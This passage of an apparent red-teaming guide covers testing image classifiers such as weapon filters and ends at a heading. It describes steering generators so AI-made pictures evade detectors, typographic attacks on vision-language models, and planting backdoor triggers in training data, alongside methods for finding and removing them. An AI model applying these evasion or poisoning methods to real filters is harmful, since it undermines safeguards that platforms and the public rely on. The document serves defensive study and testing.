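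*PolyJuice Makes It Real* (Dehdashtian, Morshed and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes a method that makes a generator produce such pictures far more often, using only the detector's "real" or "fake" output. The researchers collected 20,000 generated pictures that a detector had caught and 20,000 that it had missed, then looked for a consistent difference between the generator's internal values for the two groups. When generating new pictures, they shifted these values towards those of the missed group at each step. The same shift works for different subjects, so each picture doesn't need its own search.

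The paper tested two detectors, UFD and RINE, on pictures from three generators at three sizes. Without the shift, UFD passed an average of 59.6% of the fakes as real and RINE passed 53.7%. With it, the averages rose to 89.4% and 91.7%. The largest increase was for RINE on small pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 15.3% to 99.7%. The paper's summary describes this rise of 84 percentage points as "up to 84%", which a reader could easily mistake for the success rate.

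The attack takes little work per picture but a lot of preparation. If a detector misses 15.3% of fakes, finding 20,000 that it misses takes about 131,000 queries. A company that sells access to a generator could do this, as could a red team working with the operator, but someone limited to twenty uploads could not.

The results also varied with the set-up. When the researchers adjusted UFD's threshold for pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the shift still raised the share of pictures it missed from 18.3% to 90.8%. When they adjusted RINE's threshold for a fast version of the generator FLUX, the share rose only from 20.5% to 29.3%. They suspect this generator is harder to steer because it makes a picture in only four steps.

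Dehdashtian and colleagues then used successful attack pictures to recalibrate the detectors. In the best case, the share of ordinary fakes that a detector missed fell from 52.0% to 21.8%. The operator should also check that false alarms have not risen.

Labels are simpler for this detector than for most classifiers. Every picture from the generator is AI-made, whatever the shift does to it, so "real" is always the wrong answer. With the handgun filter, the same kind of shift might remove the gun, which would change the correct label.

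### Vision-language models used as classifiers

Models that match pictures to words may also be misled by text inside the picture. In a typographic attack, somebody writes "dog" on a picture of a cat, and the model labels it a dog. The attacker needs only a pen or basic editing software.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on several tasks. Its classification tests included photographs of objects with misleading labels attached, naturally difficult photographs, and generated pictures of animals in odd scenes. For the generated pictures, a search program repeatedly rewrote prompts to find ones that caused errors. One such prompt was "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day".

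With ten animals to choose from, CLIP models classified only 38.25% of the generated animals correctly. The search kept prompts that a classifier got wrong more than 84% of the time, so this result doesn't mean that CLIP fails on most animals in fog. SigLIP 2, a newer family of models, did best in nearly all the tests.

The researchers also tested versions of CLIP that were further trained to resist small bounded changes. These "robust" versions did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases, with accuracies of 34.17% on the difficult photographs and 31.6% on the objects with misleading labels. Stimberg and colleagues had found a similar side effect in ordinary classifiers. If a supplier describes a filter as "adversarially robust", the buyer should ask which attacks it was trained to resist and how it performs on others.

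*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) describes CLIP as still vulnerable to small bounded changes to an image, and says that protecting such models efficiently without reducing their accuracy on unaltered images is a critical challenge.

The results also depend on how testers group the labels. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* that models become less robust when attacks target broad categories, such as "mammal", as well as narrow ones, such as "cat". A weapon filter that mistakes a pistol for a revolver still blocks the picture, but one that mistakes it for a hairdryer lets it through. The red team should count an attack as successful only if it changes what the filter does with the picture.

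### What each test can show

Most attacks start from an image that the classifier classifies correctly, so a team that is not allowed to hold real target images needs a lawful proxy for them or the help of an authorised body.

| Attack type | Access needed | Usable starting image | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, for comparison | None | Any lawful image of the target, photographed or generated | The classifier copes with that type and strength of noise | Ordinary bad conditions may cause errors |
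| Small bounded change, using gradients | White-box | Same as for noise | This attack failed within this budget, though a stronger one may work | A weakness exists, but outsiders may not be able to find it |
| Small bounded change, using queries | Trial images, with labels or scores returned | Same as for noise | This attack failed with this many queries | An outsider with the same access and number of queries could succeed |
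| Transfer attack | A stand-in model, but no queries | Same as for noise | Changes calculated on these stand-in models did not carry over | An outsider could succeed without any trial images |
| Patch or physical object | White-box access or a stand-in model to design a pattern, none for simple disguises | A lawful object or replica, or a picture of one | This object failed in the conditions tested | The object works in those conditions, provided that a plain one does not |
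| Visible edit or misleading text | None, though a few trial uploads help | Any lawful image in which people can still recognise the target afterwards | The classifier copes with the edits tested, but perhaps not with new ones | Somebody with ordinary editing software could succeed |
| Steered generation, as in PolyJuice | Tens of thousands of labels or more | None, because the generator starts from a prompt | This way of steering this generator failed | Somebody with the same generator and enough queries could produce many misses |

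## Can hidden triggers be found without examples of them?

The gun seller can change only the photographs, but anyone who supplies the training data or the finished model can change the classifier itself. Suppose a contractor adds a small green star to a few hundred training pictures of handguns and labels them "no weapon". The trained filter catches ordinary handguns but lets through any handgun with a green star beside it. The star is a trigger, and researchers call the tampered model "trojaned" or "backdoored". In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) warn that no single organisation can realistically vet all the public datasets and ready-made models that AI developers use.

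### Why a test set misses a trigger

A test set shows only how a classifier handles the pictures in it. If none of 10,000 test pictures has a green star next to a gun, the tampered filter can score as well as an untampered one. If one picture in 100,000 has such a star, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one, and a single miss would look like any other error. Generating more pictures doesn't help unless somebody thinks to ask for green stars.

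Tampering doesn't always reduce accuracy much. Casper, Li and colleagues planted twelve triggers in one ImageNet classifier, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, 2023). A buyer who had never seen the original model probably wouldn't notice the drop.

### Building an image from the label

Feature synthesis works backwards. The tester picks a label, and a program builds an image that pushes the classifier towards it. With white-box access, a simple version goes like this:

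1. The program fills a small square, the patch, with random colours.
2. It pastes the patch at random positions into a batch of ordinary pictures.
3. It calculates how each number in the patch affects the score for the chosen label, then adjusts the patch to raise that score.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times.

The program looks for the patch *p* that gives the highest value of

average of log *s*(*x* with *p*) − λ · *r*(*p*)

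Here *s* is the score for the chosen label, *x* is an ordinary picture, and *r* measures how much neighbouring pixels in the patch differ. The tester sets λ, and a higher value discourages patches that look like static.

If the filter has learned to label images with green stars "no weapon", a patch that starts to resemble a green star should raise that label's score, and the search should move towards the star. But other patterns can raise the score too. A search for "cicada" may draw a cicada, or produce a meaningless texture that fools the classifier. Synthesis methods differ mainly in how they try to avoid such results.

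### Twelve planted triggers

Casper and colleagues planted the triggers themselves, so they could check whether a synthesis method helped people find the right one. They used three types. For patches, they pasted a small image into one training picture in 3,000 and changed that picture's label. For styles, they repainted one picture in 3,000 in a texture such as jaguar fur. For natural objects, they changed only the labels of some pictures that already contained an object such as a fork.

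The success rate below is the share of pictures with the trigger that received the planted label.

| Trigger | Type | Pictures it works on | Planted label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
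| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin monkey | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural object | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural object | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural object | Any | Mobile phone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural object | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The researchers compared nine synthesis methods, seven from earlier work and two of their own:

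- **TABOR** searches for a patch directly, with limits on its size.
- **Feature visualisation**, in four versions, draws an image that strongly activates one unit of the network, either the unit for the planted label or one deeper inside.
- **Adversarial patch** is close to the simple search described above.
- **Robust feature-level adversaries**, in two versions, use an image generator to make the patches, which keeps them closer to recognisable objects.
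- **SNAFUE** looks for existing images that have the same effect as synthesised patches.

Each method made 100 images per trigger and kept the ten that scored best on its own measure. The researchers gave the methods the planted label, which a red team would not know. A team testing a classifier with 1,000 labels might have to repeat the search for every label.

They then surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose what the images most resembled from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The wrong options were similar to the right one in colour or meaning.

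No single method led people to the right answer more than 50% of the time on average. SNAFUE and the two generator-based methods did best. The group that saw the results of all the methods did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the methods reliably revealed the style triggers, even though those triggers worked on 82% to 100% of pictures.

Some correct answers may have been luck, because TABOR's images looked like random noise and the researchers suspect that the noise sometimes happened to resemble the correct option more than the others. They also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, the model that matches pictures to text, but people did better and more consistently.

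### Saliency tools

A saliency tool highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier's answer. To find a trigger with one, the tester must already have a picture that contains the trigger.

Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency tools on such pictures, using only the patch triggers. They measured how closely each tool's highlights matched the patch's position across 100 pictures, for two networks. Most of the tools struggled to beat an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the classifier. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how the score changes, beat it consistently. Occlusion has known problems with very small features, very large features and combinations of features. A highlighted picture is therefore weak evidence of what caused an error.

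### Finding natural images that act like the patch

Synthesised patches are often hard to describe. Even if a patch looks like a cat, the classifier may be responding to a texture that people don't notice. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, developed SNAFUE to find photographs that have the same effect. To find what makes a classifier label envelopes as "carton", for example, SNAFUE takes four steps:

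1. It synthesises ten patches that push pictures of envelopes towards "carton".
2. It runs the patches and roughly a quarter of a million natural images through the classifier, and records the internal values just before the final scores.
3. It picks the 300 natural images whose values are most similar to those of the patches. It skips any image for which "carton" is already among the classifier's top ten labels.
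4. It pastes each of the 300 into pictures of envelopes and keeps the ten that raise the "carton" score most.

Many of the images SNAFUE kept showed cats. Anyone can understand the finding that an envelope with a cat on it may be labelled a carton, and can test it with a camera. Researchers call this a copy/paste attack because it only requires pasting one photograph into another. Nobody had planted this fault, which the researchers attribute to bias in the training pictures, so SNAFUE can also find weaknesses in classifiers that nobody has tampered with.

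SNAFUE works best on pairs of labels that the classifier already tends to confuse. The researchers tried 5,000 such pairs, with ten natural images for each. About 6.9% of the images produced the intended wrong label at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from pictures of the wrong label's subject. The method did much worse when it tried to make the classifier mistake clothing for traffic objects, such as fire engines. Only one of 1,000 natural images worked at least half the time, although the synthesised patches usually did. Even if SNAFUE finds nothing, a synthesised patch may still fool the classifier.

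SNAFUE also can't find a trigger that is missing from its image collection, and it may overlook one that is present. When Casper and colleagues added the four planted patches to the collection, the correct patch was among the final ten images in only two of four cases. Sometimes the final images share several features, such as brown animals and green grass, and a tester has to vary them one at a time to learn which matters.

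### Planted triggers and ordinary faults

Casper and colleagues warn that planted triggers may be much easier to find than ordinary faults, because planting tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the label. They also note that they tested only twelve triggers and used multiple-choice questions, so a poor score does not prove that a method is useless.

Later evidence from traffic-sign classifiers supports the warning about planted triggers. Reese and colleagues describe a search of clean and tampered models for small patches that cause errors when placed on a sign. Some patches on tampered models worked more than 80% of the time. When the original sign's label had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong label as the trigger, so the search had in effect rediscovered it. Apart from such rediscoveries, no small patch on a sign worked more than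 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

Clean models had weaknesses too, so finding a patch that causes errors does not prove that somebody tampered with the model. A red team should report the failure without assuming sabotage.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest to beat the best single method from the 2023 study, which had averaged 49% correct answers. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger guessed evenly among the eight options, about 42% had recognised it (0.42 + 0.58 / 8 ≈ 0.49).

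A team led by Jieun Yun set a record by retraining an image generator to produce patches and comparing the tampered classifier's predictions with those of a clean one. But the entrants knew the twelve triggers in advance and could adjust their methods to them. A fairer test used four secret triggers, all natural objects (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Yun's team identified all four, and so did Angus Nicolson with a method called TextCAVs.

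TextCAVs produces words instead of pictures. It measures how strongly the idea behind each word in a long list affects the classifier's score for a label, then ranks the words by how much this effect differs from the effect in a clean classifier. Both successful entries used a clean classifier for comparison, and the buyer of a commercial filter may not have one.

The second-best entry, FEUD, synthesises a patch, uses one AI model to describe it in words, and uses another to redraw it to match the description. Reese and colleagues report that people recognised a clownfish in its images 92% of the time and a fork 85% of the time, but an apple only 3% of the time. The average over all twelve triggers was about 45%, below the best result from 2023. The average for the four style triggers was 12.5%, the same as guessing.

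A realistic redrawing can also mislead. FEUD described the jaguar style as a dog standing in grass, perhaps because the planted label was a breed of dog. Before reporting a trigger, a team should add it to new pictures and check that it changes the classifier's answer.

### Detecting tampered models in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work tests only whether a model has been tampered with, which can be easier than getting people to name the trigger. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, argue that searching for a trigger pixel by pixel often produces noise that fools clean and tampered models alike. Their method starts a diffusion model from random noise, uses the classifier to steer each step towards one label and away from another, and adds fresh noise to discourage fragile patterns. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier detector that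 can also start from noise instead of real pictures.

DISTIL builds a suspected trigger without photographs but needs some to test it. It adds the trigger to photographs with the original label and measures how far their scores shift towards the wrong label. A large shift suggests tampering. A classifier with 1,000 labels has 999,000 pairs of original and wrong labels, so a faster version tests each wrong label against only the least similar original label.

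On a standard collection of tampered classifiers, DISTIL's accuracy was between 81% and 95%, depending on the attack and the dataset. On six sets of classifiers from TrojAI, it was between 78% and 85%. An older method, K-Arm, did better on three of the six but fell to 62% on the most recent set, where DISTIL reached 80%. On models that locate objects in a picture, DISTIL's accuracy was only 64%, though the next best method in the comparison reached 54%.

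Assumptions about the trigger can make a search much more effective. Reese and colleagues describe ODSCAN, a method for object detectors that looks only for patches with straight-sided outlines. It averaged 94% accuracy on 594 models, though its tests differed from DISTIL's. But such a search can miss other kinds of trigger, like a colour filter over the whole picture.

Another approach looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights. In TrojAI's 2022 image-classification round, weight analysis had a 99% chance of ranking a random tampered model as more suspicious than a random clean one, compared with 86% for the best trigger search listed. But it must be trained on many models already known to be clean or tampered with, and it does not reveal the trigger. Reese and colleagues call trigger search arguably the programme's most successful approach overall, but they still see a need for tools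 whose findings operators can interpret.

Once a team has a likely trigger, the operator can add it to correctly labelled pictures and retrain the classifier to ignore it. Reese and colleagues caution that no current repair guarantees complete removal. An operator can also screen images as they arrive. *TrojanDec* (Liu et al., 2025) predicts whether an image contains a trigger and, if so, tries to remove it, without needing a collection of clean pictures.

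## Do failures on generated images count as real failures?

Suppose a red team generates fifty pictures of handguns seen from above in dim light, and the filter misses thirty. Some of those thirty may not show a recognisable handgun, so "no weapon" may be the right answer for them. Even if all thirty do, the filter may catch handguns in real photographs taken from the same angle in the same light. Before it reports a weakness, the team has to check both what the missed pictures show and how the filter performs on comparable real photographs.

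### Does the image still show what its label says?

A test image is valid if people who know the subject can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines validity this way and distinguishes it from realism. A heavily edited photograph of a dog may look fake but still be valid because it obviously shows a dog. A valid image can also have the wrong label. If a tester asks for a 5 and the generator draws a clear 6, a classifier that answers "6" is right. An image is label-preserving only if people give it the label the tester intended.

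Riccio and Tonella tested five tools that alter images until a classifier changes its answer. Two tools changed pixels, two changed the internal values of a generative model, and one redrew digits as line graphics. The starting images showed a handwritten 5, a 5 on a house number plate, or a pizza. In all, 220 online workers judged the altered images, two per image, and the researchers dropped images on which the two disagreed.

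Human reviewers judged most of the images valid, but many no longer showed the original subject. The house-number images were supposed to show a 5, but on average only 38% of the valid ones still did. A tool called Sinvad made 100 house-number images that the classifier supposedly got wrong. The reviewers agreed on 74 of them and judged 67 valid, but only about six still showed a 5. Without the human check, a tester would have reported 100 failures instead of about six.

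The researchers also tried to automate the validity check with two programs. Each program learns to compress and rebuild the classifier's training images, and rejects any new image that it rebuilds badly. The programs accepted 84% of the test images and matched people's judgements 78% of the time. They rejected nearly all the house numbers that one tool had redrawn in black and white, although people found 61% of those valid. But they accepted every altered ImageNet picture, including some that people saw as a jumble. The programs measure how closely an image resembles the training data, not whether people can recognise it or whether its label is correct.

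*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared diffusion models with two older types of image generator. A search program repeatedly changed a generator's internal values until the classifier changed its answer, and 364 people then checked the resulting images. The table shows the results of these checks for the diffusion model's images when the search started with small changes.

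| Subject | Images the classifier got "wrong" | Valid, according to both people | Also kept the intended label | Share confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 44 | 20 | 6 | 14% |
| House numbers | 66 | 26 | 15 | 23% |
| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 78 | 47 | 29 | 37% |
| Teddy bears | 86 | 79 | 39 | 45% |
| Pizzas | 71 | 70 | 65 | 92% |

The confirmed share varied so much between subjects that a team can't correct for bad images by cutting every failure count by the same percentage. A small change to a stroke can turn one digit into another, which probably explains why digits did worst. Starting the search with larger changes didn't always lower the confirmed share, which fell to 4% for house numbers but rose to 53% for teddy bears.

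Generators have improved since 2024, but a search that rewards any change in the classifier's answer still rewards turning the object into something else. This seems to have happened with about a fifth of HyNeA's pictures in 2026.

### Can people tell that an image has been altered?

Some attacks aim to change a picture without anyone noticing. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 346 people could spot the changes made by six such attacks. Three of the attacks recolour a photograph and three alter it with a diffusion model. Each participant saw 50 real photographs and 50 images altered by one attack, and rated each from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The researchers also asked GPT-4o to rate the images on the same scale.

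| Attack | Method | People's average rating of real photographs | People's average rating of altered images | Altered images that GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Recolouring | 0.92 | −1.06 | 89% |
| cAdv | Recolouring | 0.92 | −1.67 | 90% |
| NCF | Recolouring | 1.03 | −1.69 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 1.00 | −1.39 | 89% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 0.59 | −0.52 | 29% |
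| ACA | Diffusion model | 0.72 | −1.16 | 61% |

People noticed the alterations in all six cases. To test whether an attack is imperceptible, Fazlija and colleagues use an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the average ratings of real photographs and altered images lie within 0.2 points of each other. It combines two tests, one for a difference in each direction. Finding no significant difference between the ratings would not be enough, because a study with too few participants could miss a real one. Even for AdvPP, the hardest attack to spot, the averages were 1.11 points apart.

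A human study of one attack cost about £215, while GPT-4o could rate up to 2,966 images for about $4.90. GPT-4o rated 96% of the real photographs as real and was fairly reliable on four of the attacks. But it missed most of the AdvPP images, which people also found hardest and where a second opinion would have been most useful. Newer models may do better, but a team would need to compare their ratings with people's before relying on them. Standard automatic measures of image quality did worse than GPT-4o, ranking NCF first overall even though people found its changes the most obvious.

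*SCOOTER* measures whether people notice a change, not whether they still recognise the subject. The gun seller's edits can be obvious and still fool the classifier, so a visible edit doesn't make a test image invalid. A natural-looking image, however, may no longer match its label. ACA produces new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, and *SCOOTER* didn't ask participants what those images showed.

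A red team can still screen participants as the study did. Participants had to pass a colour-vision test, pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs, and pay attention to six check images hidden among the rest. Of the 128 people recruited for the first experiment, only 74 finished without failing a check. Seventeen people who had said they were not colour-blind failed the colour-vision test, and some of those who failed it may not have been paying attention.

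### When does a failure need to carry over to photographs?

Sometimes a failure on a generated image is a real failure. If a site forbids AI-made pictures of weapons and users can upload them, its filter has to catch them. A failure also counts as real when the classifier is meant to detect AI-made images, or when an attacker could submit an altered image as it is. In these cases the team only has to confirm what the image shows and that the assumed attacker could make it.

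The question is harder when a generated image stands in for a photograph. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took models trained on ordinary street scenes and tested them on similar scenes with artificial weather and other artificial corruptions of medium severity, then on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

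They used a correlation to measure how closely the models' scores on the two tests matched. The correlation is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that a straight line can predict from the other.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Variation predicted |
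|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 types | All conditions | 0.76 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 | 7% |

An artificial corruption's appearance and name were both poor indicators of how well it predicted performance in real conditions. Artificial snow looks different from real snow but had the closest match, and artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

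Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. That is reasonable for comparing many models, but a red team usually has one classifier and wants to know how often it fails. If every model's error rate were 20 percentage points higher in real fog than in artificial fog, the correlation would be 1, but every estimate based on artificial fog would be 20 points too low. The study tested segmentation models, which label each pixel as road, car and so on, and classifiers that give one label to a whole picture may behave differently.

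### Generated images that are too easy

A classifier may do well on generated images and badly on photographs, as the network trained on Qwen images did in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*. Nine of that paper's 13 networks correctly classified more than 90% of new images from the generator whose images they were trained on, but only 10% to 39% of real photographs. A network of the same type trained on photographs correctly classified 73% of the real photographs.

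Most filters in use were probably trained at least partly on photographs, so the gap should usually be smaller. But if a supplier trained a filter on pictures from one generator and the red team tests it with the same generator, the result could make the filter look much better than it is. The operator should ask the supplier which generators it used for training.

Networks trained on photographs also classified pictures more accurately the newer the generator was. With short prompts, newer generators tend to put the object in the middle of the picture, clearly visible against a plain or blurred background. Prompts that described real photographs in detail produced more varied pictures but did little to correct the unrealistic textures. When the researchers replaced the pictures with depth maps, which have no colour or texture, the gap between training on generated pictures and training on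 real ones narrowed.

Generated images also differ from real photographs in lighting. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) compares 1,712 real photographs with pictures generated from their captions. The generated pictures looked better framed and cleaner in low light. The low-light difference averaged 0.90 standard deviations, which means the generated picture looked cleaner in about four pairs out of five if the differences follow a bell curve. A prompt for a handgun "in dim light" may therefore produce a dark but clean picture, without the grain and smeared detail of a cheap phone camera. A filter could pass that test and still miss handguns in real dim photographs.

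### Generated images that are too hard

The opposite error also happens. Smutny and Jones (2025), in *The Effects of using created Synthetic images in Computer Vision training*, tested VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier, on real and artificial pictures of cats and dogs. They counted an answer as correct if any of the classifier's top three labels was a suitable kind of cat or dog. VGG16 was correct on 83.4% of the real photographs but only 14.7% of the artificial pictures. MobileNetV3, a smaller classifier, scored 88.3% and 15.3%.

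Smutny and Jones rendered the artificial pictures with Unreal Engine, software for making video games, not with a generative model. They started from 13 fairly crude computer models of cats and 10 of dogs, and varied the camera angle, background and lighting to make more than 37,000 pictures. These still showed only 23 different animals. A classifier that has trouble with the fur on one cat model may fail on thousands of pictures of that model, so the large number of pictures makes the result look more certain than it is.

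The classifiers often mistook the rendered cats for household objects such as chests and curtains, and the dogs for brooms or goats. When VGG16 recognised an animal, it tended to be less confident in dim light or against a busy background. A red team that looked only at these renders might report that VGG16 struggles with cats in dim light, when its main difficulty was with the renders themselves.

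The renders did contain useful information. A version of VGG16 that had already learned from photographs, and was then adapted using only these renders, was 96.4% accurate at telling real cats from real dogs. The original classifier probably failed because the renders looked unfamiliar, so its failure is weak evidence of how it handles real cats.

The answer can also depend on which generator a team uses. *Data Safety* (2026) examines two artificial versions of a ten-class photo dataset. Results on the first were close to those on real photographs, but results on the second were clearly worse for many classes and models. On the second, all the classifiers tended to mistake frogs for birds and cats. A red team that had only the second version might have reported that the classifiers had a weakness with frogs.

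### How closely do the two error rates follow each other?

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* provides the most direct evidence. The study used four modern generators to recreate photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, trained 90 networks on each generator's pictures, and measured their errors on generated and real test images. Networks that made more errors on generated images also tended to make more on real ones. The relationship was closest for Qwen-Image, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation.

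This experiment based its prompts on real photographs. A red team without target images can't do that, so its generated images may be a worse guide to a classifier's errors on real ones. The researchers call error on generated images an unreliable proxy for error on real images.

They also showed how badly the proxy can fail by training networks on generated pictures with correct labels and real pictures with wrong labels. These networks had error rates of at most 0.5% on generated images and up to 99.25% on real ones. Such a gap would almost certainly not occur in normal training, but a test that used only generated images would never reveal it.

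The paper's mathematical explanation is that if some real pictures lie outside the generator's range, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be right on every generated picture and wrong on all of those real ones. Generating more pictures doesn't help, because none of them fall outside that range.

A guarantee is possible only if the classifier's answers can't change abruptly between similar pictures. For example, suppose a positive raw score means "weapon", and a generated picture of a handgun scores 2. If the score can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance between pictures, it stays positive for every picture within a distance of 2 / 0.5 = 4. The correct label must not change within that distance either. Every correctly classified generated picture then has a safe zone around it, and

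real error − lowest possible real error ≤ share of real pictures outside all the safe zones

The formula shows why variety matters. Fifty nearly identical handgun pictures have overlapping safe zones, so together they cover little more than one picture does. But a team can't calculate the share outside the zones without a sample of real pictures.

### Generators' visual signatures

Every generator also has visual habits that may affect a classifier. Peng, Li and colleagues (*Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, 2026) gave the same prompts to four leading open generators and trained a network to tell which one had made each picture. The network was right every time on prompts it had not seen in training. People choosing between two generators were right 62.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A human check will therefore miss most of these differences.

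Texture was the strongest clue. A small network given only 38 texture measurements was 99.76% accurate. Accuracy was still 98% when the researchers trained and tested on pictures blended with 80% noise, and 85% when they used pictures shrunk to two pixels by two. Adding grain or blur to test images therefore doesn't remove the signature.

The generators also filled in unspecified details differently. Qwen-Image tended to draw larger objects and dark or green backgrounds, FLUX.2 warm colours, and HunyuanImage sunlight. If a filter misses more handguns in Qwen-Image pictures, the dark backgrounds may be the cause, even if they were never in the prompts.

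A filter could respond to the differences between generators' signatures, so a team can't assume that a result from one generator will hold for another. Peng and colleagues trained their network to find these signatures, whereas a weapon filter is trained to find weapons, so their work doesn't prove that a particular filter reacts to them.

No single generator clearly resembles real photographs most closely. When Peng and colleagues gave their network real ImageNet photographs, it assigned 89% of the probability to FLUX.2. A network given only the outlines of objects assigned the highest probability to HunyuanImage instead, but only 30%.

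*GenSyn10* tested detectors of generated photographs on a generator that was not in their training data. Every detector's accuracy fell by at least 3.8 percentage points, and several passed many more fakes as real. Most still ranked nearly all the fakes as more likely to be generated than the real photographs, but the scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer separated the two groups properly. A red team should therefore record each image's score as well as whether the filter flagged it.

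### A procedure for checking a failure

Four checks can separate most false failures from real ones. They run roughly from least to most demanding, but a team that already has suitable photographs can start with those.

**1. People check what each image shows.** At least two people should label every test image, including the ones the filter caught, without knowing the prompt or the filter's answer. Their options should include "none of these" and "can't tell". The team removes images that don't show the target and separately reports how many images people disagreed on. Discarding the disputed images without reporting them could remove the hardest valid images and make the filter look better than it is.

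For example, suppose people check 100 images generated to show a gun and see no gun in 20 of them. The filter leaves 15 of those 20 unflagged and misses 15 of the 80 that do show a gun. The miss rate is 30% before the check and 19% after the 20 images without a gun are removed.

**2. Easy control set.** The team uses the same generator to make pictures the filter should easily recognize, such as handguns seen from the side in bright light. If the filter misses 30 of 50 dim pictures taken from above but only 2 of 50 easy ones, the light or the angle probably matters. If it also misses 28 of the easy ones, it has trouble with the generator's images in general, and the team learns little about dim light. Two more sets, one dim from the side and one bright from above, can separate the effects of light and angle.

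Many generators compress pictures into an internal code and turn the code back into pixels. As another control, the team can put lawful photographs that the filter classifies correctly through these two steps, changing nothing else. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* found that this round trip damaged fine detail. For networks given only fine detail, training on pictures that had made the round trip lowered accuracy on real photographs from 51.6% to about 37%. If the filter misses a handgun that it caught before the round trip, the lost detail may be the cause.

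**3. Evaluators should repeat the test with a second generator** from a different developer and, if possible, one that produces visibly different pictures. When Peng and colleagues trained their network on pictures from three generators and showed it pictures from the fourth, HiDream, it assigned 93% of them to FLUX.2. The network had to choose one of the three, so this doesn't prove that HiDream and FLUX.2 are nearly identical, but a more distinct pair would be a better test. Even if the results from both generators agree, the generators may share a fault, such as making dim scenes too clean.

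**4. The team can test a small sample of real images, if the law allows it.** For the handgun filter, they can photograph replicas from above in dim light. Even a few photographs can cast doubt on a supposed weakness. If the filter really missed 60% of such photographs and the results were independent, it would have about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of catching all five in a sample of five. Estimating the miss rate takes more photographs. If the filter misses 12 of 30, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate still runs from about 25% to 58%.

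The sample should also include conditions in which the filter did well on generated images, because those images may have been too easy. To measure the gap directly, the team can describe each photograph in a prompt, generate a matching picture and compare the filter's scores for the two. If the team is not allowed to hold real target images, an authorised body may be able to run this check and return the totals.

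| Result | What the team can say |
|---|---|
| People don't recognise the target in the image | This is not evidence of a miss |
| The filter also misses the easy control images | The filter has trouble with this generator's images, and the cause is unclear |
| The filter passes the control but fails with only one generator | The weakness is unconfirmed and may depend on the generator |
| The filter passes the control and fails with both generators | The weakness is likely, but nobody has confirmed it on photographs |
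| The filter also fails on real photographs in the same conditions | The weakness is real, and the photographs give a first estimate of how often it occurs |
| The filter passes every generated test | It copes with these images, but may still fail on photographs |

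## How are failures measured and located in the model?

Once people have checked the test images, the red team can count how often the classifier fails and look for what the failures have in common. In an invented example, an online marketplace bans fireworks and uses a classifier to flag photographs of them. The red team generates 200 pictures of fireworks in each of five conditions and discards any that the checkers don't accept as fireworks. It runs the rest through the classifier at the marketplace's usual threshold.

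| Condition | Valid pictures | Missed | Miss rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (good light, full view) | 190 | 8 | 4.2% | 2.1 to 8.1% |
| Dim light | 180 | 27 | 15.0% | 10.5 to 20.9% |
| Partly packaged | 160 | 72 | 45.0% | 37.5 to 52.7% |
| Drawings | 190 | 38 | 20.0% | 14.9 to 26.3% |
| Heavy noise | 150 | 30 | 20.0% | 14.4 to 27.1% |
| All pictures | 870 | 175 | 20.1% | 17.6 to 22.9% |

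### Confidence intervals

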